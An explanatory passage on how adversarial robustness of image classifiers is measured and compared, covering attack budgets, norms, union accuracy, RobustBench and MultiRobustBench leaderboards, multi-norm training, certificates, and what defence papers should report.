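Rankings of newer models are sensitive to the budget too. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at budgets other than its usual ones, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. Counting places can exaggerate the instability, since a tiny change in accuracy can move a model several places if other models have similar accuracy.

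To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues define a **defence frontier**, the highest accuracy that any model in the set keeps at each budget. They then score each model by how far its accuracy curve falls below the frontier over the whole range of budgets. The frontier resembles the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which instead takes the lowest accuracy that any attack produces at each budget. The scores give a single ranking, but a developer who knows which budgets matter may still prefer a model that does best at those budgets and badly elsewhere.

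### Changing the norm

A linear classifier shows why the norm can reverse an order. With two classes and weights w, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖_q

where q is 2 for ℓ2 distance and 1 for ℓ∞ distance. Suppose a narrow classifier uses one feature and a broad one gives equal weight to 100 features. For the narrow classifier, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are the same, so the two distances are equal. For the broad classifier, ‖w‖₁ is ten times ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ∞ distance is a tenth of the ℓ2 distance.

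If an input is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the narrow classifier's boundary and 1.0 from the broad one's, the broad classifier is harder to fool under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the distance is 0.5 for the narrow classifier and 0.1 for the broad one, so the narrow classifier is five times harder to fool. Changing 100 features by the same small amount gives the same ℓ∞ distance as changing one, and only the broad classifier responds to all 100 changes.

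Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between trained networks. A network that combined adversarial training with margin regularisation for ℓ2 beat the network regularised for all norms at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but lost to it at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Training for the norm used in the test does not guarantee success, because the ℓ∞ version of the same method did better than the ℓ2 version under both norms.

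### An attacker who can choose

A real attacker may be able to use either norm, and to pick whichever works for each input. Consider two defences tested against one attack of each kind, with results in per cent:

| | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack | Average | Worse of the two | Inputs that survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 70 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| Defence 2 | 55 | 50 | **52.5** | **50** | 5 to 50 |

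Defence 2 leads on the average and on the worse result. But the last column matters most against an attacker who can choose, and the separate accuracies give only a range for it. If shares a and b of the inputs survive the two attacks, the share that survives both lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Out of 100 inputs, the 20 that survive the ℓ2 attack on defence 1 might all be among the 70 that survive the ℓ∞ attack, so 20 would survive both. For defence 2, the groups of 55 and 50 survivors might have only five inputs in common. Defence 1 would then have four times as many inputs that survive both attacks as defence 2, despite scoring worse on both summary figures. At the opposite extreme, no inputs would survive both attacks on defence 1, while 50 would survive both on defence 2.

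Clean accuracy can narrow the range. An input that the model gets wrong without an attack also fails under both attacks, so if c is the clean accuracy, the lower limit rises to a + b − c. With a clean accuracy of 85 per cent, at least 20 per cent of inputs would survive both attacks on defence 2, and defence 1 could do no better than tie. If clean accuracy doesn't settle the comparison, the evaluator needs the results for each input.

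Papers define "union" scores differently. *S2O* (2026) defines union accuracy as the share of inputs that survive every norm, and notes that it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any one of them. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. By that definition, defence 1 would score 45 per cent even if at least one of the two attacks succeeded on every input.

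### What RobustBench fixes and what it omits

RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robust image classifiers, avoids many of these differences by testing every model under the same conditions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on results reported by each model's developers. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy. A warning flag marks models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

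The rules exclude models that have generally zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation each time they classify an input. These features tend to weaken standard attacks without adding much robustness, and testing these models properly requires attacks designed for the particular defence. The exclusions make the comparison more reliable, but developers can't use it to see how a randomised defence compares with others.

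The same 2024 method, MeanSparse, held the top place in all four norm-based tests that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined. It suppresses small deviations in a trained network's internal features. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
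| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

In July 2026, the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024. The leaderboard alone can't show whether progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting models.

Bunzel wanted to measure how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one overstates this loss, because the ordinary model may have a better architecture or more training data. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.04 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 13.96 for CIFAR-100 and 8.52 for ImageNet.

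The study also gives averages that include approximate matches, but the one for CIFAR-100 (17.47 points) is doubtful. The study lists the leading CIFAR-100 model as 20.21 points behind its match, which implies that the match has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34 per cent. The study uses the same figure for the matching network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, so the 20.21-point gap is probably far too large.

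RobustBench has no leaderboard for ℓ0 or ℓ1, the norms used to limit attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixels, and it shows only one point on each model's curve of accuracy against attack budget. AutoAttack isn't always the strongest test. On AttackBench's optimality score, the mixes of attacks that Scionis and colleagues built matched or beat it on 12 of 13 unseen models under ℓ2, using 4,000 queries per input while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. But the score covers the whole curve, and AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so its accuracies at the official budgets may still be close to the best available.

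### Attacks the defender did not expect

A defender can't train on every attack in advance, so *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, none designed for a particular model. Three limit the size of the change, measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The others shift pixels slightly, change their colours, warp the image elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form in two ways, or limit the perceptual distance LPIPS. Each type has 20 strengths, making 180 attacks in total.

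No model had trained on all of these attacks, and the one with the best average had trained on fewer than a tenth of them. Dai and colleagues say a defender has partial knowledge if it trained on some of the attacks in the test, and no knowledge if it trained on none. An unforeseen attack is one the defender did not train on.

Raw accuracies would mostly reflect how hard each attack is, so the benchmark compares a model with a specialist. For each attack, Dai and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on that attack alone. The model's score is

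100 × (accuracy of the model under the attack) / (accuracy of the specialist under the attack)

A model that keeps 30 per cent accuracy scores 50 if the specialist keeps 60 per cent. A larger network can score above 100 by beating the specialist. One leaderboard ranks models by their average score and another by their lowest. The top three on each were:

| Leaderboard | Training | Clean accuracy | Score |
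|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra data | 88.87 | **67.76** |
| | ℓ2 only, with a million synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Lowest | LPIPS, with a penalty for differences between attacks | 72.47 | **3.30** |
| | LPIPS | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| | No attacks, with a penalty for unstable outputs | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The three models that scored best against their worst attack ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average score. They also had the three lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models, so protecting against the worst attack may greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

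That protection was still very weak. A score of 3.30 means that the specialist kept about 30 times as much accuracy as the model, which kept at most 3.3 per cent. Guessing among ten classes would get 10 per cent. But this score comes from the single worst combination of attack type and strength, and a model that fails there may be useful against weaker attacks.

Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against. The best average score against elastic warping was 38.48, from a model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and the best against slight pixel shifts was 50.35. Longer training on LPIPS attacks raised a model's average score but lowered its worst score, mainly because elastic attacks became more effective. Larger networks often help against the attack used in training, but they generally did worse in this experiment.

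The benchmark also has a stability score, which is harder to interpret. It pairs attacks from the model's training with others of nearly equal difficulty, and divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The score is the largest of these ratios, so a near tie in difficulty can dominate it. For example, if accuracy differs by 10 points and difficulty by 0.01, the ratio is 1,000. Scores for the six models above range from 1.75 to 5,823. The model that scored 1.75 was trained on no attacks, so it has few pairs to compare, which probably explains much of its apparent stability.

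### Training against several norms at once

Training against one norm leaves a classifier open to some attacks under another because the budgets allow different changes. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 features by that amount. The resulting change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single feature by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

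*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied two ways to train against several kinds of attack. The developer can make one adversarial example of each kind and train on the average loss, or train only on the example with the highest loss. Either way, the models were less robust to an attack than models trained on that attack alone.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the norms inside one attack. At every step, the attack tries a move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The paper compares its models with those of Tramèr and Boneh on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1. It notes that attacks with random restarts might lower the accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's models, so a gap between the two methods could be partly due to how the models were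 tested.

The table from Risse and colleagues gives some idea of how much ℓ∞ accuracy is lost by covering more norms. The network regularised for all norms was 12 points less accurate at 1/255 than the one that combined regularisation with adversarial training for ℓ∞ alone, 11 points less accurate at 4/255 and 7 points less at 8/255. The ℓ∞ network also had the better curve under ℓ2. But only the ℓ∞ network used adversarial training, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to covering more norms.

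The MultiRobustBench leaderboard suggests that the training data can matter as much as the choice of norms. The model trained on ℓ2 alone, with synthetic images, had a higher average score than the model trained on three norms without extra data. It was also 10 points more accurate on clean inputs. The top three models have the same architecture, but their training methods differ in other ways.

Making several adversarial examples for every training input multiplies the computation required. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a way to reduce it by picking one norm at random for each batch and training only on attacks of that kind. Each batch then needs only one attack, however many norms the training covers, but the model trains on each norm less often.

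*S2O* adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method. It reports the best union accuracy to date for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of budgets:

| Setting | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

The smaller setting tests fewer kinds of robustness than it appears to. A change of 2/255 to every feature has an ℓ2 size of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget allows everything that the ℓ∞ budget does, and a perfect ℓ2 attack would make the ℓ∞ test redundant. At the larger setting, the ℓ∞ budget allows changes of up to 1.74 in ℓ2, beyond the limit of 1.5, so each norm covers some changes that the others don't.

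Adding attacks that are not norm-bounded makes the conflicts worse. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training on one of 21 attacks affects robustness to the others, starting from a model already robust under ℓ∞. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which make changes such as natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. The gains and losses added up to a net loss of 0.355.

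That total includes more than conflict, because in the same experiment further training on pixel attacks reduced robustness even to pixel attacks. The paper suggests that the starting model may have been far from a stable region for this training, so some of the loss could come from how training resumed.

### Upper limits and guarantees

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs. A **certificate** is a proof that no change to an input within a stated budget can alter the model's answer. The share of inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate is a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

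One kind of certificate uses the margin m between the correct class's score and the next highest score. If m can't fall by more than K per unit of ℓ2 change to the input, no change smaller than m/K can alter the label. In the three-feature linear model used earlier, m is 0.5 and K is √11, or about 3.32, so the guaranteed distance is 0.151. A deep network's exact K is hard to find, so the proof may have to use a larger value. Doubling the value used in the proof halves the guaranteed distance, even though the model's actual robustness is unchanged.

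The guarantee covers only the stated threat model. An attacker who moves each feature in that linear model by slightly more than 0.1 can change the label, because the ℓ2 size of the change is more than 0.173. The certificate is still correct, but it does not protect against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12.

Suppose attacks leave model A with 60 per cent accuracy and a certificate guarantees 40, while the figures for model B are 55 and 50. A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, and B's from 50 to 55, so either model might be better. A developer can be sure which is better only if one model's guaranteed accuracy is higher than the other's measured accuracy under attack.

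Croce and colleagues report only attack results because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. Computing robustness exactly is impractical for large networks, since the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. RobustBench's ban on random choices also excludes randomised smoothing, a well-known certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

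### What standard tests measure

The best argument for a standard test is that it has exposed many weak claims. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard included two defences from leading conferences that had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. One fell from 93.79 per cent clean accuracy to 0.26 per cent, and the other kept 0.28 per cent. Readers with only the original papers would have had to reproduce the defences and attack them to find this out.

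A fixed test also makes it possible to track progress. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues from 2018 kept 44.04 per cent accuracy. The leader in late 2020 kept 65.87 per cent, and the leader from 2024 keeps 75.28 per cent. Part of this gain comes from extra training data rather than better defences. In 2020 the same large architecture kept 65.87 per cent when trained with extra data and 57.14 per cent without it.

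In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and complain that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. Even the leading defence in 2024 fails on a quarter of small CIFAR-10 photographs under changes that people would hardly notice.

They mainly criticise research on large language models, though, where attackers have no agreed limits and researchers often can't agree on what counts as a success. They cite norm-bounded attacks as an example of a problem that researchers can define, measure and compare, and recommend finding more problems like it. Their criticism is therefore a poor reason to abandon standard tests of classifiers.

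Rando and colleagues also want papers to state whether they aim to improve security or scientific understanding. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise lists defending against a real attacker and measuring progress towards human-like robustness as separate reasons for testing. A gain on RobustBench is direct evidence of progress on a well-defined scientific problem, but its value for security depends on whether real attackers face limits similar to the benchmark's.

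Croce et al. and Rando et al. both describe norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient. It is not sufficient because a model may resist small pixel changes and still fail on a rotated image. It is necessary if the attacker can set every feature freely, but a malware author often can't, because the program must still run. A malware detector could fail a norm-bounded test on changes that no working program can produce, and still stop every real attack.

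### What a defence paper should report

A defence paper should state its threat model precisely enough for others to run attacks under the same conditions. It should specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the defence, the norm or other rule that limits changes to the input, and the range of budgets. For malware or network traffic, it should also specify what makes an input valid.

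Researchers comparing defences should report clean accuracy for the defended model and for the same network without the defence, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy the defence loses. They should also report the time needed to train and run the model, and the number of queries each attack used. They should list certified accuracy in a separate column from accuracy under attack, and state its norm and perturbation budget.

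A paper that evaluates a defence should list every attack tried, including those that failed, with the software version and settings. A name such as "PGD" isn't enough, because implementations differ. The list should include an attack designed for the defence and at least one that works without gradients.

The most useful addition would be a file listing the smallest successful change the authors found for each input under each norm. For 10,000 images and four norms, that is only 40,000 numbers. Other researchers could use the file to draw the full curves, count the inputs that survive several norms, and lower the figures when a better attack appears, none of which they can do with separate robust accuracies at one budget.

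The curves should extend well beyond the budget used in training, partly as a check on the attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. A deterministic model must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10 per cent. If the reported accuracy at that budget is higher, the attack isn't working properly.
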